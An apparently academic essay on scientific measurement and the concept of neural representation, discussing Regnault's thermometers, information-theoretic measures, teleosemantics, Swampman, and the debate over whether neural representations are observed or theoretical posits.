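Feest told Sutton (2025), in *‘Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart’*, that memory is the main example in her recent book on the subject. Researchers first identified implicit memory as a kind of memory that priming tests reveal. In a typical test, people read a list of words and later see the first few letters of a word, which they complete with whatever comes to mind. They tend to produce words from the list, even words they cannot remember seeing. People with severe amnesia do this too. At first, "implicit memory" was little more than a name for whatever produced this result. But the definition let psychologists investigate how long the effect lasts, whether it survives a change from printed to spoken words, and whether tests that depend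 on a word's meaning give similar results to tests that depend on its appearance. If the results differ, psychologists may have to revise the definition or divide the concept.

Feest's reading explains how researchers can use a definition and still revise it later. It also implies that the definition doesn't guarantee success, since a provisional definition can start either a productive investigation or one of the vicious circles that Dubova and Goldstone describe. We therefore need to explain how using a procedure could reveal its faults.

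### Regnault's thermometers

The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), provides an example. In an ordinary thermometer, a liquid expands along a tube. The maker marks the liquid's level in freezing water and in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal degrees. This gives true temperatures only if the liquid expands evenly. Not all liquids do, because when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to plot its expansion against the true temperature, but we need the thermometer to measure the true temperature.

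In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Mercury thermometers gave the readings closest to the calculated values. However, De Luc's public procedure relied on a contested theory of heat, because the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which others disputed.

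In the 1840s Victor Regnault, whose work on gases Duhem later used as an example, found a test that needed much less theory. It went like this:

1. Choose a type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass, and suppose that it shows the true temperature.
2. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if the supposition is right, all thermometers of this type must agree whenever they are equally hot.
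3. Build several thermometers of the type that differ in some respect that the type leaves open. For mercury, Regnault varied the kind of glass. For thermometers that use the pressure of a fixed volume of air, he varied how much air he put in.
4. Set them all to agree in freezing water and in boiling water.
5. Put them in the same bath, heat it to other temperatures and compare the readings.
6. If the readings differ by more than experimental error, reject the type. If they agree, keep it as a candidate.

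At high temperatures, mercury thermometers disagreed with one another by several degrees, because glass also expands when heated and different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained quite different amounts of air. Regnault therefore preferred air, but he did not claim to have shown that air expands evenly or to know what heat was. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later defined an absolute temperature from the theory of heat engines, and the air thermometer's readings turned out to be close to it.

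The test resembles the comparison of two raters, except that Regnault deliberately varied whatever might be producing the agreement. He would have learned almost nothing from agreement between two mercury thermometers made from the same glass, and agreement between two raters who learned from the same manual is similarly uninformative. A researcher could vary the conditions for raters too, by training them separately or showing them the trials from different angles. Tolman could have made his rats climb or dig for food as well as cross the grid. If digging had kept increasing after 48 hours while crossing levelled off, he would have known that at least one of them did not measure hunger alone.

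Scientists have corrected thermometers with even less theory than Regnault used. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury. Clay shrinks at such temperatures, so he made a scale from the shrinkage, starting at red heat. When he converted the scale to Fahrenheit, his air-furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. Anyone with his clay pieces could have repeated the measurement. But the chemist John Frederic Daniell pointed out that on Wedgwood's figures silver would melt at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Practical chemists knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and they knew roughly how much fuel and air it took to get from one to the other. This rough knowledge was enough to show that something was wrong with the clay scale, before anyone had a settled theory of heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia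 of Philosophy entry uses this episode to argue that what people can do with a thing, such as heat it, melt it and let it cool, gives a concept meaning beyond any one way of measuring it.

Regnault's method has two limits. First, a type of thermometer can pass the test and still be wrong, if all thermometers of that type are wrong in the same way. Second, the test can expose a disagreement, but researchers need other evidence to decide what it means. This limit matters more for young sciences. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because he assumed that temperature has a single value in any given place, and nobody seriously doubted it. But when two priming tests disagree, one may be a poor test of implicit memory, or there may be two kinds of memory. Similarly, when two measures of hunger disagree, hunger may not be one quantity.

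### How far public checking goes

If "objective" means that observers agree, a public procedure can make a description objective, and a statistic such as kappa measures how closely the observers agree. Such a procedure is useful because it excludes reports that depend on one person's eyesight or loyalties and lets an opponent repeat the work.

Whether the evidence is also independent of the disputed theory depends on where the procedure came from, and here the history of operationism is discouraging. Verhaegh finds that the Harvard psychologists mostly used it to justify the work they were already doing and to attack their rivals. Skinner used it to defend behaviourism. Stevens concluded that the sole business of psychology was to measure what organisms can discriminate, which happened to be the sort of research he did. Skinner wrote to him in 1935 that this was a heritage from the founders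 of psychophysics, and that it would take a long time to reach the topic if one started from behaviour. Both men insisted on public operations, but that did not give them a neutral way to decide which operations psychologists should perform. (Bridgman did not even agree that operations were public. He thought each scientist had to do the checking personally, and called this checking "as private as my toothache".)

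Agreement between people who follow the same instructions is very weak evidence that a concept marks a division that exists whether or not anyone describes it. Agreement between procedures that could easily have disagreed is much stronger evidence, especially when the procedures rest on different assumptions. Regnault's air thermometers had that kind of support, but Tolman's count of crossings did not. Even good support of this kind may be for something other than what the label names, as it was with Priestley's test for phlogiston.

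## What a claim of representation says

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them pictures. One region, the fusiform face area, was more active when people saw faces than when they saw other things, such as houses. Neuroscientists often describe this result by saying that activity in the region represents faces. Other laboratories can check the difference in activity by repeating the scan. But Priestley's readings were easy to check too, and he was still wrong about what they measured, so we should ask what the word "represents" adds to that measurement.

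A representation has a vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it is about and so what it can get right or wrong. Here the vehicle is a pattern of brain activity and the content is supposedly a face. Beyond this there is little agreement, and authors who answered a survey for *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* gave about as many definitions as there were replies. Still, someone who says that a neural activity represents X is usually making most or all of these claims:

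1. The activity carries information about X.
2. Similar activity goes with similar states of the world.
3. The animal uses the activity to deal with X.
4. The activity can be wrong about X.

*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) proposes four criteria that overlap with this list. The activity must correspond to X, help to cause behaviour, play a causal role that nothing else plays, and serve a purpose that it can fail to achieve. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts the kinds of evidence neuroscientists already collect, and leaves the question of what a representation is to philosophers. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) gives its own criteria.

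### Information about X

"Information" has an exact meaning here, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1940s work on communication. One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

Suppose a light is on in a random half of an experiment's trials. A cell fires in 90% of the trials with the light on and 10% of those with it off. Someone who can see the cell's activity, but not the light, tries to guess whether the light is on.

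1. Before looking at the cell, the guesser has even odds. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possibilities. For even odds it is exactly 1 bit.
2. In 100 trials, the cell will fire about 45 times with the light on and 5 times with it off. So when the cell fires, there is a 90% chance that the light is on. When it stays silent, there is a 10% chance.
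3. Either way, the guesser now has odds of nine to one. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.
4. The mutual information between the light and the cell is the uncertainty that has gone: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

This number depends on the experiment as well as the cell. If the experimenter turns the light on in one trial in 100, the same cell carries about 0.025 bits, and the chance that the light is on when the cell fires is only about one in twelve.

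Pohl and colleagues therefore prefer proportions. They divide the mutual information by the entropy of the stimulus to get what they call sensitivity, and by the entropy of the response to get specificity. Both are 0.53 in the first experiment, because each entropy is 1 bit, but they can differ. For example, a large group of neurons that varies for many reasons may have high sensitivity but low specificity, because a researcher can infer the stimulus from the activity but very little of the activity from the stimulus.

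Researchers usually estimate sensitivity by training a decoder, a statistical model that guesses the stimulus from the activity. If the decoder beats chance on new data, the activity carries some information about the stimulus, but a failure doesn't rule this out because a better decoder might succeed. A decoder may also extract information that the animal never uses. In *Ubiquitous Neocortical Decoding of Tactile Input Patterns*, Enander, Spanne and colleagues (2019) stimulated a digit on the forepaw of anaesthetised rats with different electrical patterns. They could use the firing of neurons in every area they recorded, including the primary visual cortex, to distinguish the patterns. A rat's visual cortex may use information about touch, but the decoding alone doesn't show that it does.

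Another problem is that X may be correlated with something else. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, a cell that responds to colour will seem to respond to ripeness. The experimenter needs ripe green apples to find out whether the response is invariant to colour, meaning that it doesn't change with colour when ripeness stays the same. The same problem arises in research on number. Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, respond to how many dots an animal sees, even when experimenters control for features such as the dots' density and total area. But in one human study, the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the dots, so the patch may represent a mixture of number and size.

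Even a perfect correlation is not enough for representation, because mutual information is symmetric. If the cell carries 0.53 bits about the light, the light also carries 0.53 bits about the cell, but nobody thinks the light represents the cell.

### Similar activity for similar things

A good map shows how places relate to each other as well as information about each one, so towns that are close together on the ground are also close together on the paper. Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis to look for a comparable structure in neural activity. They show an animal or a person a set of stimuli, record the pattern of activity for each, and enter the difference between every pair of patterns in a square table. If two faces produce similar patterns and a face and a house produce very different ones, the activity separates the categories and varies little within them. For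 a graded feature, such as the tilt of a line, the patterns should grow less alike as the angle between two lines increases.

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is the best-known case. It contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers who record enough of these cells at once can work out where the rat is, and many of them conclude that the rat has a map.

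Baker and colleagues treat both information and matching structure as kinds of correspondence, and they warn that some correspondence is sure to hold between brain activity and many things that the activity does not represent. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly. The activity that starts the escape matches the growing shape closely and matches danger only loosely, yet the usual assumption is that the animal represents something dangerous.

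### Use

Researchers can test whether an animal uses some neural activity by changing that activity directly and seeing what follows. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in the brains of monkeys that were judging which way a pattern of dots was moving. The neurons were in an area called MT and responded most to one direction. The monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction, although the dots had not changed. Damage to MT also makes monkeys worse at judging motion. In a similar experiment on mice, researchers stimulated place cells for a location where a mouse had earlier found a reward. The mouse did what would have been appropriate there, although it was somewhere else.

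Without an intervention, researchers can easily mistake activity that merely correlates with a behaviour for its cause. Activity may spread to a neighbouring area that plays no part in the task, and that area will then predict the behaviour about as well as the real cause does.

Baker and colleagues also require that no other activity could play the same causal role. If either of two groups of neurons would be enough to produce the behaviour, they argue, neither is *the* representation. They admit that this is hard to establish because researchers would need to observe the whole nervous system, which they can so far do only in small animals such as larval zebrafish. The requirement also seems too strict. A ship with two copies of a chart has two representations of the coast, and a brain might have duplicates too. Their better argument is that activity can respond to X and help cause X-related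 behaviour while being only one step in the causal chain, so anyone who calls it a representation should explain what it does in the mechanism.

### Error

Most philosophers would deny that something represents X if it cannot be wrong about X. Experiments can partly test whether brain activity meets this condition. Suppose a line is tilted at 30 degrees and a participant reports 25. If researchers know how later stages of the brain read the activity, they can check what angle it stood for on that trial. If it stood for 25 degrees, the activity misrepresented the line, but if it stood for 30, the error arose later.

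This test assumes that the activity is supposed to match the tilt of the line. The cell in the earlier example fires in 10% of the trials with the light off. We can call those firings false alarms only if we have already decided that the cell is about light. Otherwise they weaken the correlation, which is 0.53 bits, but they aren't errors.

### Why the retina is said to represent only light

Retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, show how much depends on that decision. People who press on a closed eye see glowing patches called phosphenes, which suggests that pressure makes these cells fire too. Suppose the cell in the example is a retinal ganglion cell and the experiment now takes place in a dark room. The experimenter presses on the eye in half the trials, and the cell fires in 90% of the trials with pressure and 10% of those without. The calculation is the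 same as before, so the cell carries 0.53 bits about pressure.

Now suppose the experimenter varies light and pressure independently, presenting each in half the trials. The cell fires in 90% of the trials with light, pressure or both, and in 10% of the trials with neither. It then carries about 0.15 bits of information about light and the same about pressure, but 0.41 bits about whether there was light *or* pressure. If a cell represented whatever it carried most information about, this one would represent "light or pressure".

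Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, argue that if we judged only by recordings, we would have to conclude that they do, and that neuroscientists rightly consider this absurd. Similarly, alcohol affects the vestibular system, the organ of balance in the inner ear, but nobody thinks that this system represents how much someone has drunk. They conclude that no amount of neuronal data can by itself decide between two claims about what neurons represent.

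The same question arises later in the visual system. When we say that a person who presses on an eye sees a glow, we are already saying what the later activity represents, so the glow doesn't settle whether the rest of the brain uses the firing to deal with light. Behaviour may not settle it either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which always moves towards whichever receptors are active, so it uses the activity in the same way in both cases. If we learned that its ancestors tended to find food in well-lit water, and that moving towards a touch had never helped them, we would have a reason to call the receptors light receptors.

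On this account, neuroscientists say that the retina represents only light because they believe that eyes are for seeing. That is a belief about function, and the evidence for it comes from outside the recordings. Nobody seriously disputes it for the eye, but other cases are harder. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex responds to anything long and thin. Two scientists can agree about every recording and still disagree about what the neuron represents. One who thinks that its job is to help the animal avoid danger may say that it represents snakes and misrepresents a garden hose. The other, who thinks that the visual cortex is there to describe the scene, may say that it represents long, thin objects and so represents the hose correctly.

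### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor posed a more general form of this difficulty in the 1980s for theories on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard example. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's mind, so the state means *dog*. One evening a fox in poor light causes the same state. The person seems to have mistaken a fox for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, then it means *dog or fox*, a disjunctive content like "light or pressure", and the person was right. Any apparent error becomes a correct use of a broader concept in the same way, so the theory can't explain how a mental state could ever be mistaken.

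Besides the fox, other unwanted causes might produce the same state, such as a drug or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" A chain of causes also connects the dog to the state, including the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina. The theory has to explain why the state is about the dog and not about the image.

One suggestion is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the fox in the dark and perhaps the finger on the eyeball, but not the image on the retina, which is there whenever anyone sees a dog in good light. Calling it abnormal to press on an eye also seems to require some idea of what eyes are for.

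Fodor answered that foxes cause the state only because dogs do, and that dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. That may work for mistaken identity, but it is less promising for the retina. Pressure seems to act on the cells independently of light, so we would expect pressure to make them fire even if light did not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers took for granted that nobody had properly solved it, though the paper's author thought the attempts had made important progress.

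### Functions that come from history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A common explanation is that hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, while the noise did nothing to preserve them. Teleosemantic theories use functions of this sort to explain a representation's content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan with the first full version, in 1984.

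Teleosemantics gives the expected answer that retinal cells represent light, because responding to light helped our ancestors survive. Responding to pressure presumably did not, so the cells are in error when someone presses on the eye. The theory allows for error because a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does.

Its supporters disagree about which part of the history matters. Fred Dretske thought that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his strict definition, a state indicates light only if, under the right background conditions, the chance of light given that state is 100%. The cell in our example does not meet this standard, since the light is off in one in ten of the trials in which the cell fires.

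Dretske also found a difficulty in his own view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly. Selection favoured both functions, because the bacteria found low oxygen *by* following the field.

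Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation, and asks what had to be true for that use to help. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so Millikan says that the frog's visual state represents frog food. On her view, the state only had to match food often enough to be useful. Karen Neander thought that a perceptual state represents the features it has the function of responding to. For a toad hunting flies, those would be the prey's visible features. She objected that Millikan's approach fits badly with the science of vision, where researchers assume that the brain represents visible features first and uses them to work out hidden ones, such as being nutritious.

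Paul Pietroski's invented case makes Millikan's answer look odder. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning towards something red. The climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators, even in kimu that have never met one and would walk into a pack of them to reach something red. Millikan accepts this result.

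So selection history can rule out pressure as the content of retinal activity and still leave several candidates. Selection history is also hard to discover. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn against "just-so stories", which assume without evidence that evolution selected something for a purpose.

### A wider notion of function, and content as a gloss

Natural selection over many generations cannot explain all content, because people represent things that are too new to have affected it, such as the recent technologies Baker and colleagues mention. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore allows more kinds of history. A system has what Shea calls a task function if it reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and if producing that outcome in the past helps explain why it does so now. The explanation can be natural selection, learning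 from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Content comes from whichever correlations or matching structures explain how the system succeeds.

Under Shea's approach, the two scientists would ask what the neuron's response to long, thin shapes has helped the animal to do. *Snake* is the better candidate if the response has mainly helped the animal to jump clear of snakes, and *long, thin object* is better if many different tasks depend on it. To find out, they would have to look at behaviour and learning as well as recordings.

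Frances Egan rejects the assumption behind all these theories that there is a fact about content to explain. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics? (2020)* describes her view. A scientific theory describes a brain process by specifying the mathematical function that the process computes and the steps it takes to compute it. Talk of edges, faces or light is an explanatory gloss that the experimenter adds, often because some stimulus reliably occurs with the activity. The gloss is useful because it connects the mathematics to the ability that the experimenter set out to explain, but it does not describe a further property of the neurons.

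For Egan, then, the retina represents light because the people who study it want to understand seeing. A doctor who wanted to know how pressure damages the eye might describe the same firing differently, and neither description would be the true one. This removes the disjunction problem, but if the content is a gloss, so is the claim that the activity is wrong. Neuroscientists who explain an illusion by saying that the brain misrepresents the length of a line would then be describing their own interests as well as the brain. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein explicitly assume instead that what neurons represent does not depend on scientists' interests.

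### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. Swampman walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, but it has no evolutionary ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, Swampman's states have no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which this was the most important reason they gave for not accepting teleosemantics.

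A neuroscientist who recorded from Swampman's retina would find the same 0.53 bits as in Davidson's. The patterns of similarity would match, and stimulating MT would shift Swampman's reports of motion in the same way. The only difference is that the neuroscientist would have no grounds for calling any of Swampman's responses errors.

The theories differ in what they imply:

| Theory | Swampman's states when it first appears |
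|---|---|
| Millikan, Dretske, Neander | No content, because nothing has selected or trained them |
| Shea | No content yet, but some as soon as they have helped it to learn or survive |
| Functions based on present goals | Content, if its behaviour is already directed at goals |
| Egan | The same mathematical description as Davidson's, and the same gloss if a scientist finds it useful |

Baker and colleagues discuss the view in the third row. It holds that a part has a function if it contributes to a goal that the whole system now pursues, whatever its past. Supporters of this view have to explain which systems have goals without implying that every thermostat has them.

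Supporters of teleosemantics can answer that many real properties depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. They also say that their theory is about what representation is, and that our intuitions about strange cases are no better a guide to this than our ability to recognise water is to its chemistry. The thought experiment alone gives me no reason to reject that answer.

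The harder problem is what content explains. Swampman catches a ball as well as Davidson does, and the same activity in the same cells produces the catch. If that activity has no content in Swampman, it is unclear what its content adds to the explanation in Davidson. A supporter can reply that content explains why Davidson has cells that work this way, whereas Swampman has them by sheer luck. That difference is real, but neuroscientists who ask how someone catches a ball usually want a different explanation.

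### Ramsey's objection to detectors

Neuroscientists often call a cell a representation of X because X reliably makes it fire and its firing leads to suitable behaviour. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objects that this describes only a detector, or causal relay. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun go off, but we can understand how the gun works without saying that the pin represents the trigger.

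Requiring a representation to have a function does not answer Ramsey's objection, because a firing pin also has a function and can fail to perform it. Ramsey is asking what makes something a representation in the first place, while teleosemantics mainly tries to explain why a representation has one content and not another. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics takes for granted a system that already uses contents.

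The objection is strongest where behaviour follows directly from the stimulus, as in the imaginary sea creature, and weaker for place cells. In one experiment, researchers gave sleeping mice rewarding brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired, and when the mice woke, they headed for the corresponding place. They were not sensing the place when they learned to value it, so the cell was doing more than relaying a stimulus. The cell's relation to other place cells also matters, because an animal can use a map to reach a place it cannot currently see. Ramsey himself accepts that maps and models of this sort represent.

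In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that scientists should not abandon a line of research because of a disputed philosophical argument, especially while nobody knows what form a good explanation of perception or memory will take. That is a good reason to keep studying detectors, but it does not show that calling them representations explains more than calling them detectors does.

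### Where measurement stops

Researchers can measure information and similarity without any theory of content. Millikan and Egan could calculate the same 0.53 bits from the same recordings. The measurements would still depend on someone having thought to vary the right things, since an experimenter who never presses on the eye won't discover the effect of pressure. Interventions can also show that activity affects behaviour, whichever theory of content is correct.

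Researchers need a theory of content when they say that the animal uses the activity to deal with X, rather than something that usually accompanies X, or that the activity was wrong. A recording can show that a cell fired with the light off, but to call this an error, researchers have to say what the firing was for. The available theories base the answer on the past, the animal's present goals or the scientist's purposes.

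In simple cases, it makes little practical difference whether researchers define function by evolutionary history or by present survival. Those who study how the worm *C. elegans* follows chemicals towards food will reach the same answer either way. But researchers disagree about the function of the primary visual cortex. Some think it evolved to encode natural scenes efficiently, others that it serves object recognition, and others that it helps to estimate how certain the brain should be. Baker and colleagues recommend that scientists either state which function they assume or report only correlations and causes. The scientists who found the cell that responds to long, thin shapes could then report what makes it fire and what happens when they silence it. They would say that it represents snakes only if they also gave their reasons for thinking that its function is to detect them.

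## Whether neural representations are observed or inferred

Philosophers have usually treated neural representations as theoretical posits, things we accept because a theory needs them to explain the evidence. They have therefore debated whether our best theories of the brain need representations. Thomson, a neuroscientist, and Piccinini, a philosopher, reject this starting point. They argue that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons. If they are right, a scientist who says that certain cells represent motion is reporting a finding and doesn't have to defend a theory of content first.

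### The comparison with neurons

People once doubted neurons too, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. Reliable stains, the electron microscope and other techniques settled the question in favour of separate cells, a view called the neuron doctrine. Scientists could trust a stain or a microscope without believing the doctrine, so the evidence had the independence that Kosso asked for.

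Thomson and Piccinini think representations have a similar history. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson posited what we now call motor representations in the 1860s, and others added sensory ones in the early 1900s. Neuroscientists have since developed many ways to record and alter the activity of cells, and these work in the same way whatever anyone thinks about representation. For Thomson and Piccinini, observing a representation means showing by experiment that a neural signal meets three criteria:

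| | Sensory representation | Motor representation |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | The signal carries information about something outside the system | The signal correlates with a future state of the body or its surroundings |
| **Mapping** | Similar signals go with similar outside states | Similar signals go with similar future states |
| **Role** | The system uses the signals to guide behaviour | The signals cause movements that bring those future states about |

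Sensory signals and commands go wrong in different ways. A signal for a spot moving left is mistaken if the spot is moving up, while a command to pick up an orange fails if the hand doesn't pick it up.

A signal could meet the criteria without satisfying the definition behind them. Thomson and Piccinini hold a version of teleosemantics, so their definition also requires the part of the brain that produces the signal to have the function of producing it. The criteria concern only what the signal does, which makes them much easier to test with an electrode.

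### Stimulating motion-sensitive cells

One of their main examples is the experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome changed monkeys' judgments of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it in detail. More than 90% of the neurons in area MT respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current at one point mostly excites cells that share a preference.

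The monkey stared at a fixed point while dots flickered inside a circle off to one side. On each trial, some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest appeared at random places. The more dots moved together, the easier it was to see their direction. When the dots disappeared, two small lights came on, one for each possible direction, and the monkey answered by looking at one of them. It got a drink for a correct answer.

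At each site, the experimenters first recorded from a cluster of neurons to find its preferred direction of motion and the part of the visual field it responded to. They put the circle of dots in that part of the field and moved the dots either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one. On half the trials, in random order, they also passed 10-microampere pulses of current through the electrode, 200 a second, for exactly as long as the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that such a current directly excites cells within about 0.085 millimetres, so the experimenters chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same for at least 0.15 millimetres along the electrode's path.

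If the judgment depends on these cells, the current should push the monkey's answers towards the cells' preferred direction. The experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant shift at 30 of them, 29 of which were towards the preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 35 million attempts.

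They measured the shift by how many more dots would have to move in the preferred direction to have the same effect as the current. The figure was 7.7% of the dots at one site and 20.1% at another. These are large effects, since a monkey in one session of a related experiment needed only 6.1% of the dots to move together to answer correctly 82% of the time.

The positions of the lights varied from site to site, and no particular eye movement went with the effect, which is evidence against the idea that the current simply made the monkeys look towards one of the lights. Along one electrode track the cells' preferred direction suddenly reversed, and stimulating two points a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed the monkey's answers in opposite directions. The current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not respond to.

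The experiment has limits, and Newsome and colleagues state several of them. They could not tell exactly which cells the current excited, and they had tailored the display to the cells to get the clearest possible result. The monkeys also had only two possible answers, so nobody knows what, if anything, the stimulation looked like to them. Still, later work supports the basic finding. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, used the same method at another university and found that stimulation also changes how quickly monkeys decide.

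Thomson and Piccinini conclude that MT contains a representation of visual motion because its cells' firing carries information about direction, neighbouring cells prefer similar directions, and the rest of the brain uses the firing to guide behaviour. Newsome and colleagues conclude that judgments of direction in this task "are based in part on the activity" of these neurons. They use the word "representation" mostly to describe how MT is organised and what they were trying to enhance with the current, so the word was part of the experiment's description before the results came in.

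### Drayson's reply

The philosopher Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, accepts experiments of this kind but denies that they change the status of representations. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thomson and Piccinini need observation to make a difference. Representations are supposed to be better established now that scientists have observed them than they were as theoretical posits.
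2. Observation makes this difference only if observing something is more than inferring it from other observations with the help of a theory.
3. Brain imaging does not let anyone observe even neural activity, which researchers have to infer from the images.
4. Recording from a single cell may let researchers observe neural activity.
5. Not all neural activity represents something, so researchers still have to show that a particular signal meets the criteria for being a representation.
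6. Those criteria, which concern content and functional role, are a theory of what representations are.
7. So researchers infer representations from neural activity plus a theory, and representations are still theoretical posits.

The third premise is about functional magnetic resonance imaging, the method behind most maps of the human brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen. Researchers compare scans from different tasks, which requires assumptions about how the brain divides up those tasks, and then average many scans. The colours in the final picture show the likelihood of activity, not its strength. Drayson compares this to inferring from puddles that it has rained, which relies on good evidence but isn't seeing the rain itself. A microelectrode is more direct, since it picks up the change in voltage when a neuron fires.

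Drayson, who does not deny that representations exist, says Thomson and Piccinini must choose what "observe" means. If it includes inference from a theory, scientists have observed representations, but this gives representations no new status, because believers in them always said that the evidence supported such an inference. If it excludes inference, observation might give representations a new status, but nobody has observed one.

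The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise. Needing a concept to recognise something can't be enough to make it a theoretical posit. A biologist needs the concept of a cell to recognise a neuron under a microscope, and if that were enough, neurons would be posits too. But one of Thomson and Piccinini's own examples suggests that the concept of representation plays a larger role than this. The electrical activity in a muscle fibre comes just before a movement and helps to cause it, and similar activity tends to go with similar movements, so it seems to meet all three motor criteria, at least roughly. Yet Thomson and Piccinini say that muscles represent nothing. In their view, muscles receive commands, and the goal-directed command that the brain sends represents the movement. That may be a sensible place to draw the line, but they drew it using a prior idea of what a representation is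 for, not from any recording of the muscle or the brain.

Drayson also notes that when they discuss working memory, Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that scientists "infer" representations. Suppose a monkey sees a red square, waits ten seconds in front of a blank screen, and then picks the red square over a blue circle. Information theory has a rule for such cases, the data processing inequality. If a stimulus *X* affects an internal state *Y*, and *X* affects the choice *Z* only through *Y*, then

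I(*X*; *Y*) ≥ I(*X*; *Z*)

where I is the mutual information. In other words, the monkey's choice can't carry more information about the square than its brain kept during the wait. If the choice carries one bit, something inside the monkey carried at least one bit.

The rule is sound, but it applies to a row of dominoes as well. If we can infer from the last domino whether someone pushed the first, the dominoes in between must have carried that information too, and nobody calls them representations. Thomson and Piccinini call this inference only a first step, and they go on to describe recordings. In one experiment, monkeys saw a spot, waited, and then had to look either towards where it had been or in the opposite direction, so the experimenters could separate memory of the spot from preparation for the eye movement. During the wait, 59% of the neurons they recorded in the prefrontal cortex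 responded according to where the spot had been, and 25% according to the coming movement. We learn far more about what the cells do from these recordings than from the inequality. But the recordings are evidence about what the activity correlates with, so Drayson's fifth and sixth premises apply to them as well.

### "If you can spray them, they are real"

Perhaps representations do not have to be observable. Hacking argued in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening* that scientists can be sure of things they cannot see if they can use them as tools. His example was an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons onto a supercooled ball of niobium to change its electric charge. He concluded that "if you can spray them, they are real". This view, called entity realism, allows someone to believe in electrons without believing any particular theory of them.

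Many philosophers doubt that belief in an entity can be neatly separated from belief in theories about it. Anyone who believes in electrons must believe that they have some properties, such as a charge, and the idea that they have those properties comes from theories. Alan Musgrave said that believing in an entity without any theory of it would be like believing in hobgoblins without believing anything about what hobgoblins are like.

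The philosopher Bence Nanay nonetheless applied Hacking's idea to the mind in 2022. He argued that we should be realists about motor representations, whatever we think of representational theories of the mind, because experimenters can change people's behaviour by manipulating these representations. He cited experiments on reaching and grasping in which experimenters changed an object's position or size and measured how the path of the arm or the width of the grip changed.

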